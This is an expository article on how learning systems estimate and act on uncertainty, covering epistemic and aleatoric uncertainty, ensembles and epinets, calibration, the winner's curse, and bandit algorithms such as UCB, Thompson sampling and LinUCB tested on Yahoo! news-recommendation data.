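# Acting on estimated uncertainty: exploration in reinforcement learning and query selection in active learning

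## What uncertainty means here, and how a learning system estimates it

In reinforcement learning and active learning, two branches of machine learning, the system's own choices determine which data it gets. Most other machine learning starts from a fixed dataset. A reinforcement learner sees the results only of the actions it tries, and an active learner gets labels only for the examples it sends to a human, an instrument or a simulation. To choose well, both must estimate what they do not yet know. Statisticians have long studied the labelling problem as optimal experimental design. The problem is harder with neural networks, because a standard network does not give a reliable error bar with its prediction.

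### The two settings

In reinforcement learning, an *agent* (a program that acts) is in some *state*, takes an *action*, receives a number called the *reward* and ends up in a new state. Its *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. For example, suppose a delivery robot is at a junction. The left corridor leads straight to a delivery worth 5 points. The right corridor gives no reward itself but leads to a hall, and the best route from the hall is worth 10 points.

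To compare the corridors the robot needs a *value function*, $Q(s,a)$: the total future reward it can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following its policy from there on. The Bellman equation ties the value of one state to the value of the next:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')\,\right]$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.9$, the right corridor is worth $0+0.9\times10=9$, so the robot should turn right. But if it has crossed the hall only twice, the 10 is a guess, and any error in it carries over into the 9. Another trip would improve the guess but would mean giving up the 5 points on the left.

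In active learning, only the accuracy of the final model counts, and there are no rewards along the way. For example, a hospital might have 10,000 unlabelled chest X-rays and enough money to pay a radiologist to label 300. The program trains a model on 20 labelled X-rays picked at random, then scores each of the remaining 9,980 using a formula called the *acquisition function*. It sends the ten with the highest scores to the radiologist, retrains the model, and repeats the process until 300 are labelled, which takes 28 rounds. The baseline is *random selection*, in which all 300 X-rays are picked at random from the pool.

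### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Suppose one person tosses a coin 10 times and gets 5 heads, and another tosses a different coin 1,000 times and gets 500. Both should estimate the chance of heads on the next toss as 0.5, but the second person has much more evidence for that estimate. The difference shows in the *posterior*, the probability distribution over the coin's unknown bias (its probability of heads) given the data. If both people began by treating every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.14 after 10 tosses and about 0.016 after 1,000.

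*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more data can reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself, which more data of the same kind does not reduce. Watching a fair coin, for example, doesn't help anyone predict the next flip. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster, who can be quite sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can put it at 20% on so little data that the estimate itself is unreliable.

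The usual way to put numbers on the two is through entropy, which measures how unpredictable an outcome is:

$$\underbrace{H[y]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,H[y\mid\theta]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the unknown quantity, which is the coin's bias in this example and the weights in a neural network. The aleatoric term is the entropy that would remain on average if $\theta$ were known. The epistemic term is the mutual information between the outcome $y$ and $\theta$, the average amount by which learning one would reduce the entropy of the other. Both coins have a total entropy of 0.693 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). About 0.040 nats of that is epistemic after 10 tosses, and about 0.0005 after 1,000.

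### Is the split well defined?

The coin is an easy case because its model (one fixed bias, independent tosses) is true. Even here, the 0.040 nats of reducible uncertainty is only a forecast, averaged over all the biases the coin might have. Endless tossing would lower the entropy from 0.693 to about 0.653 on average, but if the coin is fair, it would leave the entropy at 0.693.

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that gaps like this are part of a general problem, because researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many quantities. They have used "aleatoric" to mean the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, the entropy that would remain with infinite data, and the average-entropy term in the formula above. These four quantities differ except in special cases.

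Their replacement starts from a decision and a loss function that scores its consequences. Uncertainty is then the loss the decision-maker expects, under its own beliefs, from the best available action. This expected loss is the variance under squared error and the entropy under logarithmic loss. The reducible part is the amount by which more data would lower the expected loss. Its size is defined only once the loss, the learning method and the way of gathering data are specified.

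*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a small example in which the effect of more data on uncertainty depends on where the data are collected. All the training data come from region A, where the labels are fair coin flips. In region B, a single hidden bit determines every label. The mutual-information measure counts the uncertainty about a new point's label in B as entirely epistemic. A million more labels from A would not reduce this uncertainty, but one label from B would remove it. The measure therefore contradicts the textbook definition, under which epistemic uncertainty is whatever more training data removes.

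Young argues that active learning applies the definition literally in practice, even if, as a critic might object, everyone understands "more data" to mean data of a suitable sort. A loop that responds to high uncertainty by drawing more samples from the usual source has the literal definition built in. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) also raises a doubt about measurement, pointing to recent work that questions whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be cleanly separated in large models at all.

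A system that acts on its predictions still needs some quantity of this kind. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a drawing to which a network assigns a 0.5 chance of the label "rabbit" and 0.5 of "duck". People may disagree about the drawing, or the network may have had too few labels. A *joint* prediction of two people's labels distinguishes these cases, because the first label determines the second if labels were merely scarce, but doesn't help predict it if people really disagree.

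The coins behave the same way. The predicted chance of two heads in a row is 0.269 for the coin tossed 10 times and 0.250 for the coin tossed 1,000 times, because one more head shifts the estimate more when there have been fewer tosses. Osband and colleagues prove that a model can predict single outcomes very well and still lead to decisions no better than random guessing in some problems. Good enough joint predictions lead to near-optimal decisions in every problem of the kind they consider.

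Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of uncertainty may not matter to an agent that must decide immediately. It does matter when the agent can gather data first, and Bickford Smith and colleagues acknowledge that separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty has clear uses in that case. Any estimate of epistemic uncertainty therefore raises the question of which data would reduce that uncertainty.

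### Where the error bars come from

The coin's error bar came from an **exact posterior**, which, with a uniform prior, requires only counting heads and tails. A few other models, such as linear regression with Gaussian noise, also have exact posteriors that are easy to compute. A neural network's posterior covers every weight and can't be calculated exactly. Some sampling methods approach it if run long enough, but Osband and colleagues describe the computation they require as prohibitive for large models. When an exact posterior is misleading, the cause is usually a wrong assumption. For example, if the coin wears down and its bias drifts, the posterior after 1,000 tosses will be tightly concentrated around a bias the coin no longer has.

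A **Gaussian process** extends the exact calculation from one number to a whole function. The modeller picks a kernel $k(x,x')$, which says how strongly the function's values at two inputs should resemble each other. The data then give a mean at every input, and a variance

$$\sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-k_*^{\top}\left(K+\sigma_n^2 I\right)^{-1}k_*$$

where $k_*$ holds the kernel values between $x$ and the data points, $K$ those among the data points, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the noise. Take a common smooth kernel with length-scale 1, a prior standard deviation of 1 and a single noise-free observation. Half a unit away from it the error bar is 0.47, one unit away 0.80, and three units away practically 1 again, as if nobody had observed anything.

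The computation time of exact Gaussian process regression grows with the cube of the number of data points, so it is already slow with tens of thousands. The main risk is a poorly chosen kernel. With a fixed kernel, the variance depends on where the measurements were taken but not on their values, so a very surprising measurement leaves the error bar exactly as narrow as an expected one would.

An **ensemble** is a crude way to estimate uncertainty, but perhaps the most popular as of 2022, according to Osband and colleagues. The same network is trained several times from different random starting weights, and uncertainty is estimated from how far the copies disagree. In *JUCAL*, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) compare the copies to doctors. Several doctors who each say they cannot tell represent aleatoric uncertainty, while several who give firm but contradictory diagnoses represent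 epistemic uncertainty. Each copy needs a full training run, so ensembles normally have ten or fewer.

But disagreement depends on how the engineer trains the copies. Heiss and colleagues list batch size, learning rate, weight decay and whether each copy sees a resampled dataset as factors, and people usually set these without considering the uncertainty estimate. Young trained eight small networks on a noisy version of the region A and B problem, where the true epistemic term is 0.3681 nats however long training goes on. The ensemble's estimate fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 as the training budget grew three-thousandfold, because good training had pushed every copy to the same hedged answer.

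In another experiment, which used linear models with more parameters than data points, the scale of the starting weights determined the ensemble's variance. This matched the true variance only when that scale happened to match the prior. Young says that practical ensembles fall between these extreme cases. Even so, the cases show that disagreement can't be treated as a measure of ignorance without further checks.

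**Dropout at prediction time** needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random subset of the network's units at each training step. An engineer can leave it on after training, run the same input through the network, say, 50 times, and use the spread of the answers as an estimate of uncertainty. Early proponents interpreted this spread as an approximate posterior, but Osband and colleagues cite later work finding that the approximation can be very poor. One reason is that the engineer chooses the share of units to drop, and nothing in the procedure forces the spread to shrink as data accumulate.

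**Evidential regression** asks the network for its own error bar, in a single pass. Instead of one number the network outputs four, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which describe a distribution over the mean and variance of the target. (This $\gamma$ has nothing to do with the discount factor.) The formulas, as Rajakrishnan, Desell and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning*, apply them in a game-playing agent, are

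$$\text{prediction}=\gamma,\qquad \text{aleatoric}=\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1},\qquad \text{epistemic}=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

The epistemic part is the aleatoric part divided by $\nu$, so $\nu$ works like a count of observations. But $\nu$ is a network output, not a real count, and the network can extrapolate it as badly as any other output. Young cites a 2022 proof by Bengs and colleagues that minimising a loss does not push a model to report its uncertainty about probabilities faithfully, which is a reason for caution about the whole approach.

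One fix for ensembles, which requires little extra computation, is to add **fixed random prior networks**. Each copy's output becomes $f(x)+g(x)$, where $f$ is trained and $g$ is a random network that stays untrained. Suppose the label at some training point is 2. One copy has $g=0.8$ there, so its $f$ learns 1.2. Another has $g=-0.5$, so its $f$ learns 2.5. Both copies now output 2. Far from the training data, $f$ has not been trained to cancel $g$, so the copies' outputs still differ.

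$f$ can cancel $g$ over too wide an area. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) found this in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, on a synthetic task with clusters of data and gaps between them. A ten-member ensemble and a model with ten standard random priors both lost their uncertainty in the gaps. A model with a different random prior, built to imitate a Gaussian process, stayed uncertain there. The task's target function also came from a Gaussian process, which must have helped that model.

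The **epistemic neural network** generalises all this. It takes a second, random input $z$, the epistemic index, next to the ordinary input $x$. Holding $z$ fixed gives one consistent hypothesis about the world, and varying it gives the spread. An ensemble is the special case in which $z$ is the number of the copy. Osband and colleagues built a cheap version, the *epinet*, as a small attachment to an existing network:

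$$f(x,z)=\underbrace{\mu(x)}_{\text{base network}}+\underbrace{\sigma^{L}(x,z)}_{\text{learns}}+\underbrace{\sigma^{P}(x,z)}_{\text{fixed random prior}}$$

On ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, a network with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of those networks. Its predictions for individual images hardly changed. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) also finds the advantage in joint prediction when the test data differ from the training data. For regression, *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) adds a separate output for noise, so that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty come from different parts of the network.

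The prior is again the weak point. The engineer chooses its design and scale, which Osband and colleagues call essential for good performance. Their proof that the method can reproduce an exact posterior covers only linear models with Gaussian noise.

### Four ways to use an error bar

Under *optimism*, the learner picks the option with the highest plausible value, so a wide error bar counts in an option's favour. In *Thompson sampling*, it draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior and acts as if that hypothesis were true. A learner choosing by *information gain* makes the observation expected to most reduce its uncertainty about some unknown quantity, regardless of immediate reward. *Pessimism* means picking the option with the best plausible worst case, which penalises wide error bars.

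### Calibration, and why averages mislead

An uncertainty estimate is *calibrated* if it matches the errors that actually occur. It should rain on about 70% of the days when a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, and about 90% of a model's 90% intervals should contain the true value. Plain neural networks are often miscalibrated, and Heiss and colleagues note that ensembles are not calibrated by default either. The standard fix, temperature scaling, adjusts all predictions with one number chosen on held-out data.

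That corrects calibration only on average. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions with 90% intervals. For the 900 close to the training data, the intervals are slightly too wide and 95% contain the truth. For the 100 far from the data, only 45% do. In total, 855 + 45 = 900 intervals contain the truth, so calibration looks perfect. But an active learner or an exploring agent picks from those 100, because it looks for unusual predictions. Heiss and colleagues describe this pattern in real networks that are overconfident far from the data and underconfident near it. A single correction factor cannot fix both errors.

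Their own method uses one number to scale each ensemble member's probabilities and another to scale the disagreement between members. On text classification, it lowered the standard penalty for misplaced confidence by up to 15%, and a calibrated ensemble of 5 could beat a temperature-scaled one of 50. They call these results preliminary. No recalibration can help in Young's region B, because a model that answers 50/50 there passes every calibration check, even though a single label would resolve the uncertainty.

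Picking the best of many options makes things worse, even with no gap in the data. Take three options that are all truly worth 0, and measure each with an independent error of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three measurements will be about 0.85 on average. With 100 such options it will be about 2.5. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name in decision analysis. For the best-measured of $K$ candidates, assessed on fresh data, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected overstatement as

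$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the measured values, $h^2$ the share of their variance that reflects true differences, and $\kappa_K$ the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. A rule that accepts only apparent improvements can add to the bias. If a change truly does harm of size $e$ and the measurement noise also has size $e$, the changes that get through look better than they are by $1.53e$ on average.

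A correct posterior would avoid the winner's curse, since it already pulls extreme estimates towards the average by the right amount. A model that is only accurate and calibrated on past data may not avoid it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the model is accurate, stable and calibrated, past treatments were assigned at random, and a separate sample is used for checking. The model is a straight line, so the treatment it ranks highest is at the end of the range, where data are sparse. It predicts a large benefit there, but the true benefit is zero.

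Better calibration helps in practice, though how much varies. *Bayesian optimisation* searches for the best setting of a function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate, using a probabilistic model to choose each trial. Overconfident models can slow this search or leave it at a poor local optimum, according to *Online Calibrated and Conformal Prediction Improves Bayesian Optimization* (2021). *Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* (2023) tests a method that recalibrates the model during the search. On the SixHump test function, the average minimum found improved from -0.378 to -1.029, close to the function's true minimum. On the two-dimensional Ackley function, it improved from 9.9 to 8.3, but with a reported spread of about 3.5 either way and only five runs, that difference is hard to distinguish from chance.

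The direction of the error also matters. An agent that overrates an option tries it, gets a poor result and corrects the estimate. If the estimate is too low and the error bar too narrow, the agent never tries the option, so it never corrects the estimate. A system that must choose from old data, without further trials, cannot correct either error.

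## Choosing which news article to show

In 2009 the front page of Yahoo! had one large slot for a featured story. Editors kept a pool of candidate articles, about 20 on average, and refreshed it every hour. For each visitor, a program picked one article for the slot and recorded whether the visitor clicked on it. There was no way to tell whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one. An article that got few clicks in its first hundred showings could therefore stop being shown while its real appeal was still unknown.

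Statisticians call this a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts. Each article is an *arm*, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 for no click. In a *contextual* bandit, the program also has some information about the visitor. Unlike the delivery robot's choice of corridor, the choice of article doesn't affect what comes next, because it doesn't change which visitor arrives. The program therefore doesn't need to plan ahead, but only to balance showing the article that looks best against learning about the others.

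### Regret

*Regret* is the reward lost by not having taken the best action from the start. Over $T$ visits it is

$$R(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[r_{t,a_t^*}-r_{t,a_t}\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward from a showing, $a_t$ is the article that visitor $t$ saw, and $a_t^*$ is the article with the highest click rate for that visitor. Suppose article A has a true click rate of 5% and article B has one of 3%. Each showing of B then yields 0.02 fewer clicks on average than a showing of A.

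The simplest way to explore is *ε-greedy*, which shows a random article on a fixed fraction ε of visits and the article with the best record on the rest. With ε at 10% and only A and B in the pool, B gets 5% of visits forever, which loses 1,000 clicks per million visits. This is *linear* regret. A good rule should make regret grow more slowly than $T$, so that the average loss per visitor falls towards zero.

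### Two rules for the same two articles

UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002, is a simple form of optimism. It starts from Hoeffding's inequality. For $n$ independent rewards between 0 and 1, the chance that the true mean exceeds the observed mean by $c$ or more is at most $e^{-2nc^2}$. UCB1 sets this chance to $t^{-4}$, where $t$ is the number of visits so far, which makes it small enough for the total chance of error to stay finite however long the program runs. Solving $e^{-2nc^2}=t^{-4}$ for $c$ gives the bonus, and the program shows the article with the highest index:

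$$\text{index}=\text{mean}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

Suppose article A has 50 clicks in 1,000 showings and article B has 3 in 100, so $t$ is 1,100. A's index is 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.17 and B's is 0.03 + 0.37 = 0.40, so UCB1 shows B.

Thompson sampling starts from a posterior distribution for each article's click rate. With uniform priors, the posteriors are Beta(51, 951) for A and Beta(4, 98) for B. The program draws one click rate from each and shows the article with the higher draw. B's draw is higher with probability 0.25, so the program shows B on about one visit in four.

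The rules differ so much because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any rewards between 0 and 1, including the worst case, in which rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5. Clicks at a rate of 3% have a standard deviation of only 0.17, but the inequality doesn't use this. B's bonus is therefore about 20 times the standard deviation of its posterior, which is 0.019. In effect, UCB1 allows for a true click rate of 40% in an article with 3 clicks in 100 showings. If B's observed rate stays at 3%, UCB1 shows it about 640 more times in a row before A's index overtakes it.

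A tighter bound that accounts for the low click rate narrows the gap. Chapelle and Li used one for their version of UCB in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*. With this formula, the indices are 0.076 for A and 0.146 for B. The program still shows B, but it would return to A much sooner.

### How low regret can go

In 1985 Lai and Robbins proved a limit for any rule that performs reasonably well on every problem of this kind. For clicks, with $p^*$ the best click rate and $p_i$ the others, the limit is

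$$R(T)\;\ge\;\ln T\left[\sum_{i}\frac{p^*-p_i}{D(p_i\,\|\,p^*)}+o(1)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly data from an article with rate $p_i$ rule out the rate $p^*$. The term $o(1)$ vanishes as $T$ grows. Regret must therefore grow at least in proportion to $\ln T$, because a program can never be certain that a weak article isn't the best one. For A and B the leading term is about $4.1\ln T$, or 57 clicks after a million visits.

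UCB1 has the guarantee

$$R(T)\;\le\;\sum_i\frac{8\ln T}{\Delta_i}+\left(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\sum_i\Delta_i$$

where $\Delta_i=p^*-p_i$. This is also logarithmic, but for A and B it comes to about 5,500 clicks after a million visits, almost 100 times the limit. For Thompson sampling with clicks, the guarantee is

$$R(T)\;\le\;(1+\epsilon)\ln T\sum_i\frac{\Delta_i}{D(p_i\,\|\,p^*)}+O\!\left(\frac{K}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

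for $K$ articles and any small positive $\epsilon$, so its leading term can come as close to the limit as one likes. These formulas become useless when two articles are almost equally good, since $\Delta_i$ is then close to 0. A second type of guarantee, which holds for both rules, covers gaps of every size at once and grows as $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$.

### LinUCB and the visitor's features

UCB1 treats all visitors alike. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, extended optimism to visitors with different tastes. Their method, LinUCB, describes a visitor by a list of numbers $x$ and assumes that the click rate of article $a$ is a weighted sum of those numbers, $x^\top\theta_a$. It estimates the weights by ridge regression (a linear fit that shrinks the weights towards zero) and shows the article with the highest value of

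$$x^\top\hat\theta_a+\alpha\sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1}x},\qquad A_a=I+\sum_{\text{showings of }a}x\,x^\top$$

The square root is large when few similar visitors have seen the article. Suppose every visitor is either a student, with $x=(1,0)$, or a pensioner, with $x=(0,1)$. If 1,000 students and no pensioners have seen an article, its bonus is $0.03\alpha$ for the next student and $\alpha$ for the first pensioner.

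Theory gives a value for $\alpha$, but Li and colleagues note that this value may be too cautious in practice, and tuned $\alpha$ on real data instead. Tuning avoids much of the wasted exploration in the A and B example. They also tested a *hybrid* version in which articles share some of their weights, so a click on one article about politics also informs the estimate for another.

Li and colleagues started with more than 1,000 yes/no facts about each visitor's age, sex, location and past behaviour on Yahoo! sites. They reduced these to six numbers: the visitor's degree of membership in each of five clusters of readers, and a constant.

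### Testing a rule on old data

A log of past visits records whether each visitor clicked the article they saw. If a new rule would have shown a different article, the log doesn't show whether the visitor would have clicked it. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by using visits from May 2009 in which Yahoo! had picked the article uniformly at random. They tuned each method on about 4.7 million visits from one day and tested it on about 36 million from a later week.

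Their *replay* method goes through the log one visit at a time. The rule under test uses the visitor's features to pick an article. If its pick matches the article in the log, the evaluator adds the click or lack of one to the rule's score, and the rule learns from it. Otherwise, the evaluator discards the visit and the rule learns nothing. With 20 articles in the pool, the evaluator keeps one visit in 20, or about 1.8 million out of 36 million.

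Because the logged choice was random, the surviving visits have the same distribution as live visits under the new rule. Li and colleagues prove that the resulting click-rate estimate is unbiased if visitors are independent draws from one fixed population. A companion paper, *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010), applies the method to the same front-page panel. Replay needs a small pool of options, so Chapelle and Li could not use it for advertising, where a typical page had hundreds of eligible ads and hardly any visits would have survived.

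### What the exploration gained

Li and colleagues divided the traffic into a *learning* part, where the program explored, and a *deployment* part, where it showed whichever article currently had the highest estimate. They repeated the test with the program learning from only 1% of the data, to imitate a much larger pool of articles. The click rates below are multiples of the rate for random selection.

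| Method | Deployment, all data | Learning, all data | Deployment, 1% of data | Learning, 1% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, no features | 1.596 | 1.326 | 1.234 | 1.139 |
| UCB, no features | 1.594 | 1.569 | 1.354 | 1.220 |
| ε-greedy, visitor features | 1.769 | 1.309 | 1.262 | 1.183 |
| LinUCB, visitor features | 1.795 | 1.647 | 1.382 | 1.197 |
| ε-greedy, hybrid | 1.739 | 1.521 | 1.342 | 1.200 |
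| LinUCB, hybrid | 1.730 | 1.663 | 1.482 | 1.446 |

The paper's headline result is that LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than an ε-greedy program that had no information about visitors (1.795 against 1.596). With the same features as LinUCB, ε-greedy got a rise of 10.8%. So personalisation accounts for most of the gain, and exploring by uncertainty raised clicks by about another 1.5%.

Exploring by uncertainty mattered more in two other comparisons. In the learning traffic, UCB without features got 18% more clicks than ε-greedy without features, because it wasted fewer visits on articles that its data already showed to be poor. Random exploration also finds the good articles when data are plentiful, but with only 1% of the data, hybrid LinUCB got 10% more deployment clicks than hybrid ε-greedy.

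Li and colleagues ran each method only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. They argue that the dataset is large enough to make the numbers reliable, but the learning click rate of ε-greedy with visitor features was 1.529 with 20% of the data and only 1.309 with all of it. They tuned ε separately at each data size, which may explain part of this difference.

### Thompson sampling, from 1933 to 2011

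William Thompson proposed his rule in *Biometrika* in 1933 for choosing between two medical treatments. The share of patients given each treatment would depend on the probability that it was the better one. Few people took up the idea, although several researchers later rediscovered it independently. Wyatt gave a first proof of convergence in 1997, and in 2000 Strens applied the rule to environments with many states. By 2010 Graepel and colleagues at Microsoft had reported on a related Bayesian system for search advertising.

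In 2011 Chapelle and Li wrote that Thompson sampling was still "surprisingly unpopular", and suggested that this was due to a lack of theory. They knew of only two analyses, both of which covered only the limit of infinite data. In their simulations with 10 or 100 arms, Thompson sampling had lower regret than UCB, and its regret grew at close to the Lai–Robbins rate. Agrawal and Goyal published a regret bound for finite $T$ in 2012, and the method soon became standard.

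Chapelle and Li replayed 34 million random article showings from Yahoo!'s front page, covering a week in June 2009. They gave each article its own logistic regression (a model that turns a weighted sum into a probability) and compared the rules when click data arrived every 10, 30 or 60 minutes. UCB did well with a short delay but got much worse as the delay grew. With a one-hour delay, Thompson sampling was significantly better than the other methods.

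Delay matters in the A and B example because UCB1 shows B to every visitor until new data arrive, while Thompson sampling shows B to a quarter of them and A to the rest. Chapelle and Li measured the effect of delay in a simulation with ten items and a million steps. With feedback after every step, UCB had a regret of 24,145 and Thompson sampling 9,105. With feedback every 1,000 steps, the figures were 226,220 and 59,256.

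They also tested the rules on 66,373 real ads with simulated clicks. Thompson sampling had a regret of 3.81%, the best version of LinUCB 4.14%, a program that never explored on purpose 5.00%, and random selection 31.95%. The program that never explored on purpose did fairly well, possibly because the changing mix of visitors and pages made it try different ads anyway. The uncertainty estimates were well calibrated, with 95% intervals containing the true click rate 95.1% of the time. But the simulated clicks came from a logistic model like the one the program was fitting, which made good calibration easier than it would be with real visitors.

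Chapelle and Li lowered regret a little further, to 3.72%, by halving the posterior's standard deviations before drawing from it, which made the program explore less. In their simulations, narrowing the posterior this way often reduced average regret over realistic periods, but it occasionally led to a very large loss.

### Paying for information about the best action

Optimism and Thompson sampling try only actions that could turn out to be the best. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) criticizes them mainly for this, because an action that is certainly not the best can still reveal which one is.

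Their example has $K$ ordinary actions. Action $\theta$, which is equally likely to be any of them, gives a reward of 1, and the others give 0. Action 0 is an extra action that gives a reward of $1/(2\theta)$. This reward is at most $1/2$, so action 0 is never the best choice, but observing the reward identifies $\theta$ exactly. Optimism and Thompson sampling never take action 0. They try the ordinary actions one by one, and with $K=100$ they make 49.5 wrong guesses on average.

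*Information-directed sampling* chooses a probability distribution $\pi$ over actions that minimises the *information ratio*

$$\Psi_t(\pi)=\frac{\Delta_t(\pi)^2}{g_t(\pi)}$$

where $\Delta_t(\pi)$ is the expected regret of the next action and $g_t(\pi)$ is its information gain about which action is best. With $K=100$, an ordinary action has an expected regret of 0.99 and an information gain of 0.056 nats, so its ratio is 17.5. Action 0 has an expected regret of 0.97 and an information gain of 4.6 nats, for a ratio of 0.21. The program takes action 0 once and then takes the winner every time, with a total regret of about 1.

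In this example, a program that only maximised its next expected reward would also begin with action 0, which has an average reward of 0.026, compared with 0.01 for a guess. The other two rules fail because they choose only actions that might be best, which has little to do with how much reward must be given up to get the information.

The square in the ratio leads directly to a regret bound. If the ratio never exceeds $\Psi$, the expected regret of each step is at most $\sqrt{\Psi g_t}$. The information gains cannot add up to more than $H(A^*)$, the initial entropy of the best action. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

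$$R(T)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{\Psi g_t}\;\le\;\sqrt{\Psi\,T\,H(A^*)}$$

It matters that $g_t$ measures only information about the best action. Russo and Van Roy describe a shop that can display its whole range, which is always the best choice. A program designed to seek all information about a customer's tastes might hide her favourite product to find out which is her second favourite. Information-directed sampling would not do this, because knowing her second favourite could not change what the shop should display.

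A closer parallel to a news page is a shop that can show $m$ products at once to a customer of unknown type. If the shop knew her type, it would show only products of that type, so optimism and Thompson sampling test one type at a time. Information-directed sampling shows products of $m$ different types at once. In the limiting case where her reviews almost perfectly reveal whether a product matches her type, it finds her type about $m$ times faster.

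The main drawback of information-directed sampling is that it needs a lot of computation, because the program must estimate the expected information gain of the available actions at every step. *TS-UCB* (2020), which compares several rules on Yahoo! logs from October 2011, uses a modified evaluation procedure solely to make information-directed sampling run faster.

### When the posterior is wrong

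The guarantees for Thompson sampling assume draws from the exact posterior. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) examines what happens when the draws come from an approximation. In one simulation, two arms had mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, but their prior means were 0.1 and 0.9. The program updated the posterior correctly, then drew from a distorted copy whose standard deviation was either 4.5 or 0.3 times the correct value. Over 100 rounds, both distortions led to more regret than exact sampling. The program kept returning to the worse arm when the copy was too wide, and when it was too narrow, the program mostly stuck to that arm and never collected the data that would have corrected its estimates.

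Phan and colleagues also prove that a very small error can cause linear regret if it persists. One of their constructions moves a little probability from "A is better" to "B is better" in every round. Even when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posterior and the approximation is at most 0.01 nats, this can send about 1% of visits to B forever. At the click rates above, this would lose about 2,000 clicks over ten million visits, compared with the Lai–Robbins limit of about 66.

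In a second construction, the algorithm never shows A. This requires a prior that favours B and under which B's results carry no information about which article is better. The exact posterior then stays as uncertain as it was at the start, so the approximation remains close to it by the usual measures. Using more computing power to bring the two closer may not help, because the problem is the lack of data about A.

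Showing a random article now and then fixes this kind of under-exploration. In theory, it is enough to do this with probability $1/t$ on visit $t$, which adds up to only about 14 random showings in the first million visits. In simulations with 50 arms, a somewhat higher rate lowered the regret of an ensemble of five models and of *variational inference*, which replaces the posterior with the closest distribution of a simpler form. Random showings don't help when the approximation explores too much.

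These proofs show what a small error can do in the worst case, and Phan and colleagues point out that low regret is still possible. *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2024) gives a more favourable result for linear models, where Thompson sampling and a Bayesian form of UCB can keep their original regret rates under approximate inference.

### Good predictors that choose badly

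In *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018) tested how much this matters with neural networks. They turned ordinary datasets into contextual bandits and ran Thompson sampling 50 times with each of many approximate posteriors. Many methods that had done well in prediction did badly when their estimates had to guide choices.

On the Covertype dataset, a variational method called Bayes by Backprop had 58% of the regret of random selection, compared with 28% for a plain network that always took the action with the highest prediction. On the Statlog dataset, Bayes by Backprop had 12.6% of the regret of random selection with its default settings and 1.9% with settings tuned on that same dataset. A live system often can't be tuned in advance, so the 12.6% figure may be more relevant.

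Riquelme and colleagues blame slow convergence. These methods learn their predictions and their uncertainty together, and the uncertainty estimates need long training to become reliable. A bandit program has to act long before then, and its early choices determine what data it collects later. Their most robust neural method separates the two tasks by using a network to turn the context into useful features, then calculating an exact posterior for a linear model on top of them. With default settings, its regret was 29.9% of that of random selection on Covertype and 0.9% on Statlog.

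They also show why the usual check on an approximation, its distance from the exact posterior, can miss the failure. Suppose a program gets stuck on a poor action. After thousands of trials, its approximate posterior matches the exact one for that action, and both remain close to the prior for all the others. The distance between the two posteriors is small, although the regret is already very large.

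Some of the real datasets needed little exploration, so Riquelme and colleagues designed a harder test, the *wheel bandit*. One safe action always gives a reward of about 1.2. In a thin outer ring of contexts, one of the four other actions gives about 50, but elsewhere all four give about 1. If the ring begins at 95% of the wheel's radius, it contains just under 10% of the contexts. Dropout, random noise in the weights, and ensembles trained on resampled data all helped on some of the real datasets, but they could not solve the hard synthetic exploration tasks.

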